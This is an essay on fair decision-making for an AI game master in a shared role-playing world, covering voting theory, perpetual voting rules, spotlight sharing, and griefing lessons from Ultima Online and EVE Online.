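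*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a different rule removes the incentive to misreport. Three people rate something, and the group adopts the average. One of them thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the others to say 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the 3 that person wants. If the group adopts the median, the middle rating, the result is 6 whether that person reports 3 or 0.

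The median suits questions whose answers fall on a single scale, such as how much of the evening should be fighting. Suppose the players' ideal settings are 10, 8, 7, 2 and 1. The median is 7, and Dara, who wants 2, can't lower it by saying 0. This works as long as each player likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. The game master can't use the median to choose among the siege, the intrigue and the expedition, because they don't fall on one scale.

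### What no voting rule can do

A vote among three or more options can also go wrong when everyone votes honestly. In the example below, adapted from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters choose what a village in the game should build.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wall | Harbour | Market |
| 4 | Wall | Market | Harbour |
| 9 | Harbour | Market | Wall |
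| 4 | Market | Wall | Harbour |
| 2 | Market | Harbour | Wall |

The voters prefer the wall to the harbour by 12 to 11, the harbour to the market by 13 to 10, and the market to the wall by 15 to 8. Whatever the village builds, a majority would have preferred something else. Three well-known voting methods give three different winners. The Borda count elects the market by giving two points for a first place and one for a second. Instant runoff elects the wall by removing the option with the fewest first places and transferring its votes. Ranked pairs elects the harbour by ignoring the narrowest of the three majorities.

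The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer method can avoid all such trouble. His theorem applies to two or more voters (a finite number) and at least three options. It concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into one group ranking and meet four conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The group ranking covers all the options and never goes in a circle.
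3. If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
4. The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on any other option.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which the group prefers any X to any Y whenever one particular voter does.

Voting methods usually give up the fourth condition, which gives power to whoever writes the list of options, in this case the game master. Under the Borda count, the siege gets 6 points, the expedition 5 and the intrigue 4. Suppose the game master lists the expedition twice, by land and by sea, and everybody slightly prefers to go by land. A first place is now worth three points, a second two and a third one. The expedition by land gets 10 points and beats the siege, which gets 9, even though nobody's tastes have changed and no player likes the expedition best.

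Under other rules, a duplicate can hurt the option it copies. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Language models easily produce several versions of one idea, so the operator should have near-duplicates merged before a vote. The operator should also let players add their own options.

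The warning from Fickinger and colleagues about misreported wishes rests on a second theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. It applies to voting rules that accept every possible combination of strict rankings and return exactly one winner, without using chance. If at least three options can win, and no voter can ever get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning the winner is always the same voter's favourite among the options that can win.

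A game world can relax several of these assumptions:

- **Using scores instead of rankings** avoids Arrow's theorem, provided that Ana's 10 means about the same as Dara's. It doesn't prevent lying, as Ana's zeros show. Gibbard's own version of the theorem covers scoring too.
- **Restricting the question** to one dial makes the median safe from exaggeration.
- **Using chance** can remove the reward for lying. The game master draws one player's name and follows that player's favourite, so nobody gains by naming a false one. The siege has a 60% chance and the intrigue 40%. But a draw like this could also burn a city because one player out of 200 fancied it.
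- **Having more than one winner** is something a game can do more easily than a parliament. Ana, Ben and Chen can besiege the castle while Dara and Eli work on the court inside it.

Splitting up is often the best answer for an evening. Conitzer and colleagues suggest the same for people who can't agree on a restaurant, but they warn that it can divide a group needlessly and that the parts may conflict. For example, Dara might persuade the baron to surrender, and Ana might breach the wall an hour later. That could be a good scene in a game, as long as the players came for a shared story and still get one.

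Halpern and colleagues describe a different use of chance, the maximal lottery, which sets the odds so that, on average, no other option or lottery would beat it in a majority comparison. For the village, the odds are 7 in 11 for the harbour, 3 in 11 for the wall and 1 in 11 for the market. For the party, however, the siege beats each of the other options by three votes to two, so it wins the lottery every time, and Dara and Eli would do better with names drawn from a hat.

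Keeping scores secret until everyone has answered makes lying harder to plan, though friends who have played together for months can guess each other's scores. Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on this kind of ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. An online world also has to stop people from voting twice through extra accounts.

### What should never go to a vote

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that personal freedom can conflict with unanimous preferences. Suppose a rule for ranking a group's options gives two people each the final say over at least one pair of options, and ranks X above Y whenever everyone prefers X to Y. For some combinations of preferences, the rule will rank options in a circle, leaving no best option.

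The party can run into this problem with a magic crown that grants great power and slowly drives its wearer mad. Ana would prefer that nobody wear it, but she trusts her own knight with it more than Dara's reckless courtier. Dara most wants the solemn knight to wear it, because she would love to see the knight go mad. Her second choice is her own courtier, and her last is leaving the crown in its box.

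| Who wears the crown | Ana's score | Dara's score | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Ana's knight | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Dara's courtier | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

If each player controls her own character, Ana declines the crown and Dara's courtier puts it on. Yet both players would have preferred the knight to wear it. A game master that followed the sum, least misery or the product would put the crown on the knight, inflicting madness on a character whose player had refused it.

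The game master should accept the less popular result. It can suggest a deal in which Ana's knight wears the crown and Dara's courtier swears to obey him, but Ana must be free to refuse. People play role-playing games in large part because they can decide what their own characters do, and the scores for a single scene don't measure what a player loses when that control becomes negotiable.

The same reasoning supports letting each player control their own secrets and content limits, and it also applies to a character's death. If Ana's knight charges the wall and the dice go badly, he may die under the rules everyone accepted, but her companions can't vote to kill him for the sake of a moving scene.

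*Position* (2026), an essay arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, would also put a fixed set of limits ahead of preferences. It accepts that this rules out many things people want. But whoever writes the limits gains power. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what is restricted, who decided it and whether the restriction affects some groups more than others. For example, if the founder exempts the royal treasury from all votes, the players who came for politics lose the most.

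### The vote hidden in training

Conitzer and colleagues considered a much larger group than a party. Developers train a language model to maximise a single score that combines the judgments of many people who disagree, usually without anybody having chosen a rule for combining them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot box". Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose the rule, whose judgments to collect, and in what form to collect them.

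One proposal is to have a jury rank each set of possible replies and to combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training. Another is to simulate a vote each time the system replies. The system writes several candidates, predicts how a representative set of people would rate each one, and returns the winner.

In later work on the hidden rule, Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, standard training ranks replies exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count favours replies that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and its critics say it rewards blandness. A game master trained this way might therefore lean towards scenes that nobody minds much. Near-copies of a reply can also distort the ranking, and Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies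 with many near-copies.

Under realistic conditions, the training can fail even to respect a unanimous preference. A real model has to score replies it has never seen, so it uses one shared formula for all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a formula can rank a reply below another that every judge liked less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) has a more hopeful result for a simplified class of models. It turns the search for the highest total benefit into a standard kind of optimisation problem, and the same method can accommodate other goals, such as fairness.

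The whole approach also faces objections. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites work by Mishra from 2023 to argue that training on human feedback must override some people's personal preferences, whichever rule it uses. *Position* cites a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to replace preference matching with standards negotiated by everyone affected. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that how a group makes its choices may matter more for social stability than how well a single AI represents everyone's views. This last point has some force at a gaming table, where Dara might cheerfully lose a vote she understood, while Ana could resent an intrigue that a formula imposed on her.

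An AI could also choose the rule to suit the group. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained two small language models on people's opinions of group decisions. Their system applies six rules to the same ratings, uses one of the models to predict how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find each result, and recommends the best one. In a study with 284 participants, its restaurant choices for invented groups of five scored highest for consensus. The paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about whether they also scored highest for satisfaction or for fairness.

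Some of those groups were split into two camps, like the party. But the participants judged fictional diners, who could not lie to get a better dinner. A rule that changes with the scores is also harder for players to check. If the game master switched from the sum to the product on the night Dara wanted an intrigue, Ana would suspect favouritism even if the prediction behind the switch was sound.

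The simulated vote is easier to adapt to a game, because players won't want to stop and score three options at every crossroads. For small decisions, the game master can predict each player's scores from past play and apply the published rule. Before a large one, such as whether to begin a siege that will take the whole evening, it should show each player their own predicted scores. If it predicted that Dara would give the siege a 4 and she says it should be a 1, it uses her number.

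## Sharing attention and influence over months

A rule for choosing scenes that is fair once can be unfair when the party uses it every week. If the majority decides each of the next ten scenes, Ana, Ben and Chen get ten battles, and Dara and Eli get no intrigue. Choosing the scene with the highest product of the players' scores has the opposite problem, because intrigue will win all ten times if nobody's tastes change.

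Zhu and Ontañón call such rules static because they combine preferences in the same way every time. They argue that a player whose preferences always lose is more likely to quit, which also harms the game for those who stay. In their example, most players in a group have mastered the basics but one is still struggling, and a majority vote would never give that player the practice they need. The claim about quitting is plausible but untested, since the paper sets out research problems and contains no experiment.

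### A radio station with a memory

One exception Zhu and Ontañón mention is Poolcasting, an internet radio station that chooses songs to suit whoever is listening. Baccigalupo and Plaza (2007), in *A Case-Based Song Scheduler for Group Customised Radio*, give each song $S$ a group score:

$$G(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(S)\,(1-\omega_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of listeners, $g_i(S)$ is how much listener $i$ likes song $S$ (from −1 to 1), and $\omega_i$ is how satisfied that listener is with recent songs (from 0 to 1). The more satisfied a listener is, the less their taste counts.

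In the paper's example, the first song is the favourite of two listeners, and the third listener mildly dislikes it. The first two then have a satisfaction of 0.9 and the third has 0.42, so in choosing the next song, the third listener's taste counts for 0.58 and the others' for 0.1 each. The station next plays a song that the third listener loves and one of the others dislikes, whereas a vote would have pleased the same two people again.

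Past satisfaction also counts for less over time. In the example, each song counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, so a song from ten songs ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest. With a similar setting, a game master would no longer be making up for a scene Dara disliked in March by the time June came.

When Baccigalupo and Plaza wrote their paper, the station had about 20 users on an internal network, and they had not yet measured satisfaction. *Poolcasting* (2009) describes a year in which tens of people used the station. Games are also harder to share than radio, because a listener who dislikes a song waits a few minutes for the next one, while Dara may wait a week. Poolcasting also gives the lowest possible score to any song that even one listener hates. In the party, that rule would bring back Ana's veto.

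### Ten scenes for five players

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) starts with a group much like the party. Five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Lackner thinks they should eat French food 60% of the time, even though a majority prefers it every week.

Perpetual voting is his name for rules that take earlier results into account. Before each scene, players name the options they would be happy with. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. The weights then change, and two of his rules do this as follows:

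- **Perpetual Reset** adds 1 to the weight of each disappointed player and returns each satisfied player to 1.
- **Perpetual Consensus** makes the winners pay. Everyone receives 1 after each scene, and the winning side pays a total equal to the number of players. When battle wins, Ana, Ben and Chen pay 5/3 each. When intrigue wins, Dara and Eli pay 5/2 each.

The table gives the weight of each battle player, then of each intrigue player, followed by the totals for the two sides.

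| Scene | Reset: weights | Totals | Winner | Consensus: weights | Totals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 3–2 | Battle | 1 and 1 | 3–2 | Battle |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3–4 | Intrigue | 1/3 and 2 | 1–4 | Intrigue |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 6–2 | Battle | 4/3 and 1/2 | 4–1 | Battle |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 3–4 | Intrigue | 2/3 and 3/2 | 2–3 | Intrigue |
| 5 | 2 and 1 | 6–2 | Battle | 5/3 and 0 | 5–0 | Battle |
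| 6 | 1 and 2 | 3–4 | Intrigue | 1 and 1 | 3–2 | Battle |
| 7 | 2 and 1 | 6–2 | Battle | 1/3 and 2 | 1–4 | Intrigue |
| 8 | 1 and 2 | 3–4 | Intrigue | 4/3 and 1/2 | 4–1 | Battle |
| 9 | 2 and 1 | 6–2 | Battle | 2/3 and 3/2 | 2–3 | Intrigue |
| 10 | 1 and 2 | 3–4 | Intrigue | 5/3 and 0 | 5–0 | Battle |

Reset produces five battles and five intrigues, and Consensus produces six and four. An even split has some appeal because every player gets the same number of scenes they like. But Reset would produce the same split without Chen, so his wishes make no difference. Under Consensus, the three battle players get three fifths of the scenes, which matches their share of the group.

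The product went wrong earlier because it was applied to each evening separately. If it instead multiplies the number of scenes each player has enjoyed over the whole period, it also gives six battles and four intrigues. That split scores 6 × 6 × 6 × 4 × 4, or 3,456, compared with 3,125 for five of each.

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) is about how much total value a group loses by sharing. With the scores from the baron's city, ten sieges are worth 320 points to the party, while six sieges and four intrigues are worth 308. The mixed schedule lowers Ana's total from 100 to 72 and raises Dara's from 10 to 46. For this party, at least, a loss of 12 points seems small.

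### How the rules can fail

Lackner tests eight rules against three requirements. When tastes never change, each group should get its proportional share. A choice that everyone agrees on shouldn't affect later ones. There should be a limit on how many times in a row a player can lose. He finds that only one rule, Consensus, meets all three.

Reset fails the second test, and a game master could easily run into this problem. Suppose battle wins, which raises Dara's and Eli's weights to 2. Then all five players agree on a victory feast. Everybody is satisfied, so all the weights return to 1, and battle wins again. If the game master schedules a feast after every battle, the intrigue never happens. Under Consensus, each player would lose 1 for that first feast and get 1 back, so Dara and Eli would keep their weight. But the formula subtracts nothing from a player whose weight is already zero,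 so that player would gain weight from a feast. Leaving unanimous scenes out of the tally is simpler.

*Perpetual Voting*, a second paper by Lackner and Maly (2021), proves that a rule that counts only a player's wins, or only their losses, puts no limit on losing streaks. A player who won often in the spring could lose every vote from then on. The paper also shows that Consensus isn't perfectly proportional. When players' tastes don't change, no group gets more than its share rounded up, but a group can get less than its share rounded down.

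The limits on losing streaks work much better for a party than for the whole world. Under Reset, a player in a group of five can lose at most seven times in a row, but in a group of 200 the maximum is 397. Lackner's proven limit for Consensus grows with the square of the group's size, from about ten scenes for five players to about 10,000 for 200, or nearly 28 years at one scene a day. Real streaks may be much shorter, but the operator shouldn't promise 200 players that everyone will soon get their way.

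Many groups of friends would take turns choosing. Over ten scenes, this also gives the party six battles and four intrigues, and nobody waits longer than five scenes. Lackner and Maly reject it because each choice reflects only one person's wishes. On Dara's turn, the party might play an intrigue that three players dislike when a masked ball with a duel would have pleased all five. Drawing names at random has the same fault, and over ten draws there is also about a one-in-six chance that the party gets two intrigues or fewer.

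Players can also lie to gain voting weight. Suppose everyone's weight is 1 and all five would enjoy a feast, but Dara and Eli claim they would enjoy only an intrigue. The feast wins by three votes to two. Dara and Eli enjoy it, but because they are counted as disappointed, their weight rises and they win the next scene. Lackner and Maly left open how well these rules resist lying, and *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) takes up that question. In a party the damage is small, since the lie brings the intrigue forward by one scene, but it is a reason to keep the stakes of any single choice low.

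### Threats to leave

Zhu and Ontañón suggest that counting disappointments may be too simple. If the aim is to stop players leaving, they write, players who are unlikely to quit should get less weight. They add that a system could give more weight to influencers, so that the effect spreads to other players.

A player would soon learn how to benefit from this. If Ana announces after each intrigue that she is thinking of quitting, her weight goes up. Dara loves the world and would never leave, so her weight goes down and she loses the scenes she likes.

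The same reasoning favours players who spend more. An operator that wants to protect its income would weight each player's risk of leaving by what that player pays. Suppose one more disappointment raises any player's chance of quitting by ten percentage points. Ana pays $60 a month and the other four pay $10 each. Disappointing Ana costs the operator an expected $6 a month, while disappointing all four of the others costs $4, so the operator does better by favouring Ana over the rest of the party combined. Training a system to keep revenue up produces this preference even if nobody intends it.

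The weights should therefore exclude payment and the predicted risk of quitting, and the operator should publish what they include. A player who hasn't had a scene they like for weeks will already have a high weight. When there are signs that a player is about to leave, the game master can still use them as a reason to ask privately what is wrong. If the player says the fights are too hard, a patient fencing teacher may help more than an extra vote.

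### Loud and quiet players

Even when the party gets the right scenes, one player can dominate all of them. Role-players call a player's share of the game master's attention, and of the scenes that matter, "spotlight". Suppose Ana sends 60 messages in one evening, Ben 40, Chen 30, Dara 12 and Eli 8. If the game master answers every message at the same length, Ana gets 40% of its replies and Eli about 5%.

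In *The Social Monster*, a forum thread about his online campaign Maladon, Stephen D (2016) warns that overbearing characters can end up dictating everything. He asks players to leave a scene now and then so that somebody else can have it. For example, a virtuous paladin might see to the horses while a shadier companion makes a deal. One of his players doubted that any game master could give everyone enough spotlight, since a day has only 24 hours.

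An AI game master has less trouble finding time for each player, because it can talk to Eli for as long as he likes while also talking to Ana. But important scenes are still scarce, since only one character can take the crown and a dragon can be killed only once. The game master should therefore focus more on how often each player's decisions change the world in ways that others notice than on how many words it exchanges with each player. If Eli hasn't made such a decision for three sessions, the captain could ask Eli's character for advice, or a letter could arrive in a code that only Eli's character can read.

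Some quiet players are happy to watch, so the game master should ask Eli privately whether he is one of them. If he turns down a chance, it should still count toward his share. Otherwise he could refuse small scenes for months and build up a claim to the coronation.

### Players who come and go

Lackner's basic model has the same voters in every round, which is rarely true of a game that lasts for years. Ben Robbins ran a well-known tabletop campaign, West Marches, for a little over two years with no regular time or party. He described it in a series of blog posts from 2007, *Grand Experiments*. The players arranged each session themselves, and the average player took part in about a third of them. If attendance had been random, any two players would have played together in about one session in nine.

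In a persistent world, the tally of past scenes should follow each player from one party to the next. A separate tally for each party would have been useless in West Marches, where players moved between parties.

Places in a session can also be scarce. Maladon, which Stephen D loosely based on West Marches, mostly gave places to whoever signed up first, so players raced for them. A player who worked long hours usually found every place taken. The group discussed limiting each player to three sessions in every four, giving each player a token to spend on a place, and prioritising anyone who had missed the previous session. This last rule is close to Perpetual Reset with a memory of one session. Lackner criticises storable votes, a voting system similar to the tokens, because minorities have to plan when to spend their votes to get a fair share. Game players may mind that less than most voters,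 but tokens would still favour those who plan well.

Some groups have made the format work. *Reflections on an 8-month, in-person West Marches campaign* reports that 11 of the 15 original players stayed to the end. The organiser thought the format gave more for the effort than any other, but sacrificed complex adventures and deep character development. *West Marches Keeps My RPG Dreams Alive* reports 19 sessions with 15 different people in six months. Both are enthusiasts' accounts of groups run by people. An AI game master could do better on character development because it can keep track of every character's unresolved storylines, though a scene about Dara's long-lost mother would still have to wait until Dara is there.

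It is better to freeze a player's weight while they are away, so that nobody gains influence by missing scenes. If Reset counts each missed scene as a disappointment, Eli comes back from six scenes away with a weight of 7. Ana, Ben and Chen have 6 between them even when all three have just lost a vote, so Eli could overrule them alone.

Some decisions affect people who are away, such as whether to burn the street where Eli's character lives. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) considers AI delegates that stand in for missing voters. A delegate could oppose the fire on Eli's behalf, within the standing orders he left. It shouldn't vote for intrigues while he is away, because he wouldn't be there to enjoy them and, under Consensus, he would lose voting weight if they won.

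Absent players also miss news. In a column for The Alexandrian on open tables, which are campaigns that anyone in a large pool can join for a session, Alexander sends everyone headlines about events such as a burned church. He keeps smaller events in play for three or four sessions so that several groups run into them. He also warns that a player may find the only treasure map and never play again. He prefers to leave more clues in the world, because making players pool all their information would end the fun of secrets. His players have traded information with each other, and somebody with a map could auction it.

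### Many game masters at once

An operator with 40 parties would probably run many copies of the AI at once, and two copies could promise the same crown to different players. Human campaigns with several game masters have had to deal with this problem. In the forum thread *What is a West Marches game?*, one contributor describes an online world whose game masters mostly kept to their own dungeons and areas. That avoids most contradictions, but it would make a war across the whole map difficult to run.

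In organised play programmes such as the D&D Adventurers League, players can take the same character to tables run by different game masters, who all use common rules. Two tables can play the same adventure separately, so the same villain can die at both. This is fair because everyone gets a chance at him, but it can't work in a persistent world, where he can die only once.

Copies of an AI game master can share one world state, which human game masters usually can't. Before a copy offers anyone the crown, it should reserve the crown in that shared state, where the other copies should see the reservation. The copies also need common limits on rewards, or players will ask for the most generous copy.

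### Newcomers and veterans

Some rules for sharing influence become very unfair when a newcomer joins. One of Lackner's rules gives each player a weight of 1/(1 + the number of scenes they have already enjoyed). In the party, it produces six battles and four intrigues if battle wins ties. But a newcomer has a weight of 1, while a veteran who has enjoyed 99 scenes has a weight of 1/100, so the newcomer could outvote 99 such veterans. A rule that only adds weight for each loss would instead favor long-standing players.

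A newcomer should start with the group's average weight. Under Consensus that average is always 1, because the winners together lose as much weight as everybody receives. In one of Baccigalupo and Plaza's examples, Poolcasting plays a new listener's favourite first and then favours somebody else. A game master could welcome new players in the same way, but only once per person, or people would keep coming back under new names.

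Newcomers also have a lot to catch up on. Alexander recommends at most a two-page handout or five minutes of explanation, even at the fiftieth session. In his Castle Blackmoor campaign, the introduction got shorter until it mentioned little more than a castle with a dungeon underneath. He also suggests usually making new players' characters new in town. Finn's character can then ask what any stranger would ask, and other players have a reason to talk to him.

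An equal vote won't help Finn much if others already own everything. Suppose the first 40 players claimed all 40 riverside plots in the first week. A farm that grows by 5% a month is more than three times as big after two years, so a newcomer who works just as hard will never catch up. Veterans have earned some of that lead and would rightly object if the game master took it away. The operator can occasionally open new land, let claims lapse after a long and well-advertised period without use, and offer some interesting work, such as spying or exploring, that doesn't require property.

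### What can't be undone

The voting rules above treat every scene as equally important. Suppose Dara and Eli win nine scenes out of ten, and in the tenth Ana, Ben and Chen burn down the royal court. By the tally, the intrigue players would have done very well, but the place where they played would be gone.

The operator could make such decisions use up more voting weight. If burning the court counts as five scenes under Consensus, every player receives 5 and the winners give up 25 between them. Starting from equal weights, Dara and Eli would then win the next four votes, and the overall balance would stay at six to four. But they would win four scenes of intrigue after the court they needed for them had burned. The game master would need to replace it, perhaps with a court in exile where the surviving nobles blame each other for the fire.

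Large and permanent changes should also happen slowly. A siege of the capital could take three weeks, with public warnings and a chance for anyone affected to join in, so that nobody returns from a weekend away to find the city gone. But the players affected shouldn't be able to veto the change. If the capital can never fall, players who wanted a lasting world will learn that their actions have no lasting effect on it.

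A reset restarts the world, which undoes even permanent changes and puts Finn level with the veterans. Starborne's matches last for months, so a player who starts badly will eventually get another chance. But a reset also destroys what people have built, and that loss matters more in a game about characters and friendships than in a war game. A compromise is to return land and political offices to the common pool at the end of each season, while characters keep their names, memories and relationships. The operator should tell players the length of a season before they join. However, a player who expects to lose everything on Sunday has little reason to honour a treaty on Saturday. If the characters will remember the betrayal next season, that player has a reason to keep the treaty.

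## Preventing and answering griefing

Griefing is play whose purpose is to spoil the game for others. It can consist entirely of legal moves, as when a player spends a month making sure that another player can't enjoy the game. Betrayal isn't necessarily griefing, since a player who breaks a treaty the day before a reset may simply be playing well. The game master has to stop griefing without driving out the villains who make a shared world interesting.

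### Whether the victim agreed

*Defining grief play in MMORPGs* (Foo and Koivisto, 2004) separates griefing from greed in large online role-playing games. A passage quoted by Grafiati, a bibliography site, describes grief play as disrupting another player's experience, "usually with specific intention", and greed play as a subtler form in which the player doesn't mean to disrupt anything but is the only one who benefits. For example, Ana is greedy if she takes every magic ring the party finds because she wants the rings, while Ben is griefing if he throws them into the river so that nobody can have them.

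Other people can't see a player's intention, and the player may not be aware of it either. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) reviews earlier research and calls the boundary of griefing unclear, because customs and rules differ between games. Griefers may not recognise their own behaviour as griefing. Others are open about it. *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture*, by Lin and Sun, describes players in Taiwan who organised themselves into griefer groups. Such players are easier to deal with than Ben, who thinks he is being funny.

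A game master can more easily check whether the victim agreed to this kind of play. In *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling*, Raph Koster, the lead designer of the early online world Ultima Online, describes killing another player's character in an older, text-only game. By his account, both belonged to a guild whose members accepted that they could attack one another. They laughed about it, and Koster helped the victim recover what he had lost. The same killing would have been griefing if the victim had not accepted that risk.

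By this test, cruelty in the story doesn't by itself count as griefing. Eli isn't griefing when he opens the castle to the baron's soldiers, because everyone joined a world that allows betrayal. But if Ben follows Finn around and interrupts every conversation Finn tries to have, he may well be griefing, even though no character gets hurt.

But joining a world is only rough evidence of what a player has agreed to. Finn may have accepted that other players could rob him without imagining that 20 veterans do little else. Agreeing to a kind of play also doesn't mean accepting any amount of it. Chen signed up for betrayals like being captured by Eli, but if Eli recaptures Chen's character after every escape for three weeks, Chen is effectively shut out of the game. The operator should therefore also ask whether the victim could have foreseen the risk and can still get out of it.

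### Ultima Online divides its world

Ultima Online's designers had planned for 300 players at a time, but about nine months before the game's 1997 release, the company asked them for 3,000, according to *A UO postmortem of sorts* (Koster, 2000). They decided against a switch that would let each player turn off combat with other players, because people had got around such switches in the text games they knew, for example by healing the monster another player was fighting. Instead, they built safe towns and left the rest of the policing to the players.

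The players couldn't do it because they had no way to keep track of offenders, so the developers made the game record each character's notoriety. *So Let's Get Practical* (Koster, 1998) explains that this system was a poor way to identify criminals because it put different kinds of behaviour on one scale. Its replacement tracked one kind of behaviour and marked offenders in red. The penalties for repeated murder had little effect. Murderers had a red name, couldn't enter towns, and lost 10% of their abilities at each death (Altered Gamer, *History Of Multiplayer PC Games*).

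The company also used human game masters to police players. That costs money, and Sanderson warned in a *Game Developer* article comparing online games that staff who step into players' quarrels often leave hard feelings whatever they decide. An AI game master would cost less, but its decisions would probably cause just as much resentment.

In 2000, Ultima Online added a second copy of its world, Trammel, where players could not attack anyone who hadn't agreed to fight. Gordon Walton, the executive producer at the time, later said that the game had been losing more than 70% of its new players within 60 days and that Trammel doubled the number of subscribers, according to MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online*. Players who killed others lost their victims, whom Walton called "sheep to shear", and didn't enjoy hunting each other. Walton also thought the game became less intense and felt less real for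 everyone.

Walton estimated that only about 5% of former customers came back, and that most of them soon left again. He wrote that people had "divorced" the game, according to Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015). An operator should therefore set up protected areas before the first newcomers arrive.

These are Walton's own recollections, 15 years later, of a decision he was responsible for. Trammel arrived as part of an expansion, which may itself have attracted some subscribers. But a doubling is a large effect, and Walton is frank about what the game lost. Koster had strongly opposed dividing the world, but by June 2000 he had also come to like having safe and wild areas. He still disliked switches, and he thought separate servers for player combat were a waste of resources because few players who prey on others want to play only with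 each other.

### EVE Online permits betrayal

EVE Online, a space game that opened in 2003, took nearly the opposite approach. Its rules allow scamming, confidence tricks and theft unless the swindler uses a charity as cover, according to *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* by the developer, CCP Games (the independent company Fenris Creations since 2026). The rules do forbid harassing the real person behind a character, and in a statement that EVE News 24 (2014) republished, CCP promised to discipline the accounts of players who did so. The company also bars people it considers dangerous from its official gatherings, according to its *Addressing Community Safety*.

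Some people join EVE for the crime. A player who later ran a large fraud himself writes in *Currin Trading* that a magazine article about a 2005 heist drew tens of thousands of new players. He is not a neutral source, but the game has lasted. An average of about 23,000 accounts were online during one week of August 2026, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026), and Fenris reports record monthly revenue for November 2025.

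However, of the 600,000 people who tried EVE in one year, only about 10% played for longer than a week, according to PC Gamer's *EVE Online to implement grief counselling*. The game is also very hard to learn, so other players aren't the only reason people quit.

An EVE rule protects new players from griefing in the star systems where they complete the tutorial (Askiras, 2014, in *GM Post*). It does not protect veterans who visit those systems or beginners who leave for lawless space. Kotaku reports that CCP bans anyone who runs a scam in the starting systems.

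The most useful evidence comes from wars in EVE, where players form companies called corporations. For a fee, one corporation could declare war on another and attack its members even in the safest part of space. According to Kotaku Australia, a data scientist at CCP, EVE's developer, reported in 2018 that activity in the targeted corporations fell sharply and did not recover after the war. EVE News 24's *War Declarations The Pink Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports that five corporations had declared half of all wars in the previous year, and that defenders lost about 105 ships for each one the attackers lost. Most of the defenders had probably joined a corporation for companionship and did not want a war.

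CCP kept war but, from December 2018, allowed only groups that owned a structure in space, such as a base, to declare it or become a target. A player who builds a group's first structure gets an explanation of the risk, according to CCP Games' *War Declaration Changes* (2018). The data gave the criterion some support. Defenders without a structure hardly fought, destroying 0.0034 ships on average, compared with 1.655 for defenders with one.

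Players soon saw that they could get around the new rule by giving the intended victim a structure and then declaring war. Tora Bushido, leader of the mercenary group Marmite, described the trick to EVE News 24 in October. When the rule took effect in December, every corporation refused such gifts by default.

Bushido also disputed the figures. The kill records of Marmite and another aggressive group showed at most 30 to 40 victims for each loss of their own. In 2015, CCP had said that being killed didn't drive newcomers away. Both of CCP's findings could be true, since losing one ship may be exciting, while weeks of war can make it pointless to log in. People who play a lot in their first weeks have more chances to be killed, so a link between dying and staying doesn't show that dying makes people stay.

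Faylee Freir, a leader of the other group, thought the worst damage came from small gangs that pick five or ten weak targets, not big groups that declare war on everybody. If so, an operator that looks only at who starts the most fights will watch the wrong players, so it also needs to look at who keeps losing.

Protected players still trade with everyone else, so protecting them can affect the whole economy. Bushido predicted that miners who no longer feared attack would flood the market, though Freir doubted that the effect would be large. Litchfield (2025) reports in *How do you get fresh blood in a 22-year-old infamously impenetrable MMO* that, according to CCP staff, EVE's economy limits how far they can shelter newcomers. Koster saw a related problem, in which players abandon dangerous areas because they earn more in safe ones. Land in a protected region should therefore yield less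 than land in a dangerous one.

A world of 200 players could combine the two approaches. The capital and its surroundings would be safe, as in Trammel. Elsewhere, only players who claimed a castle or a trade route could be robbed or besieged, and the game master would explain this before they made the claim. Finn could travel and rent a room in the border town without becoming a target.

### When the narrator does the harm

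In Ultima Online, griefers could use only the tools that the programmers had built. Even so, Koster warned in *The Man Behind the Curtain* that the more players can change a world, the more ways they will find to harm each other. With an AI game master, players can try anything they can put into words.

Suppose Finn's character runs a bakery in the capital, where players can't attack each other, and another player, Ben, has decided to make Finn miserable. On Monday, Ben pays a gossip to say the bread makes people ill. On Tuesday, he tips off a tax inspector. By Friday, he has persuaded the priest to denounce the baker from the pulpit. Ben never goes near the shop, and each request looks like ordinary court intrigue. The game master then describes customers sneering and doors slamming in Finn's private account of events. The townspeople remember what they've heard, so they keep snubbing the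 baker after Ben has logged off.

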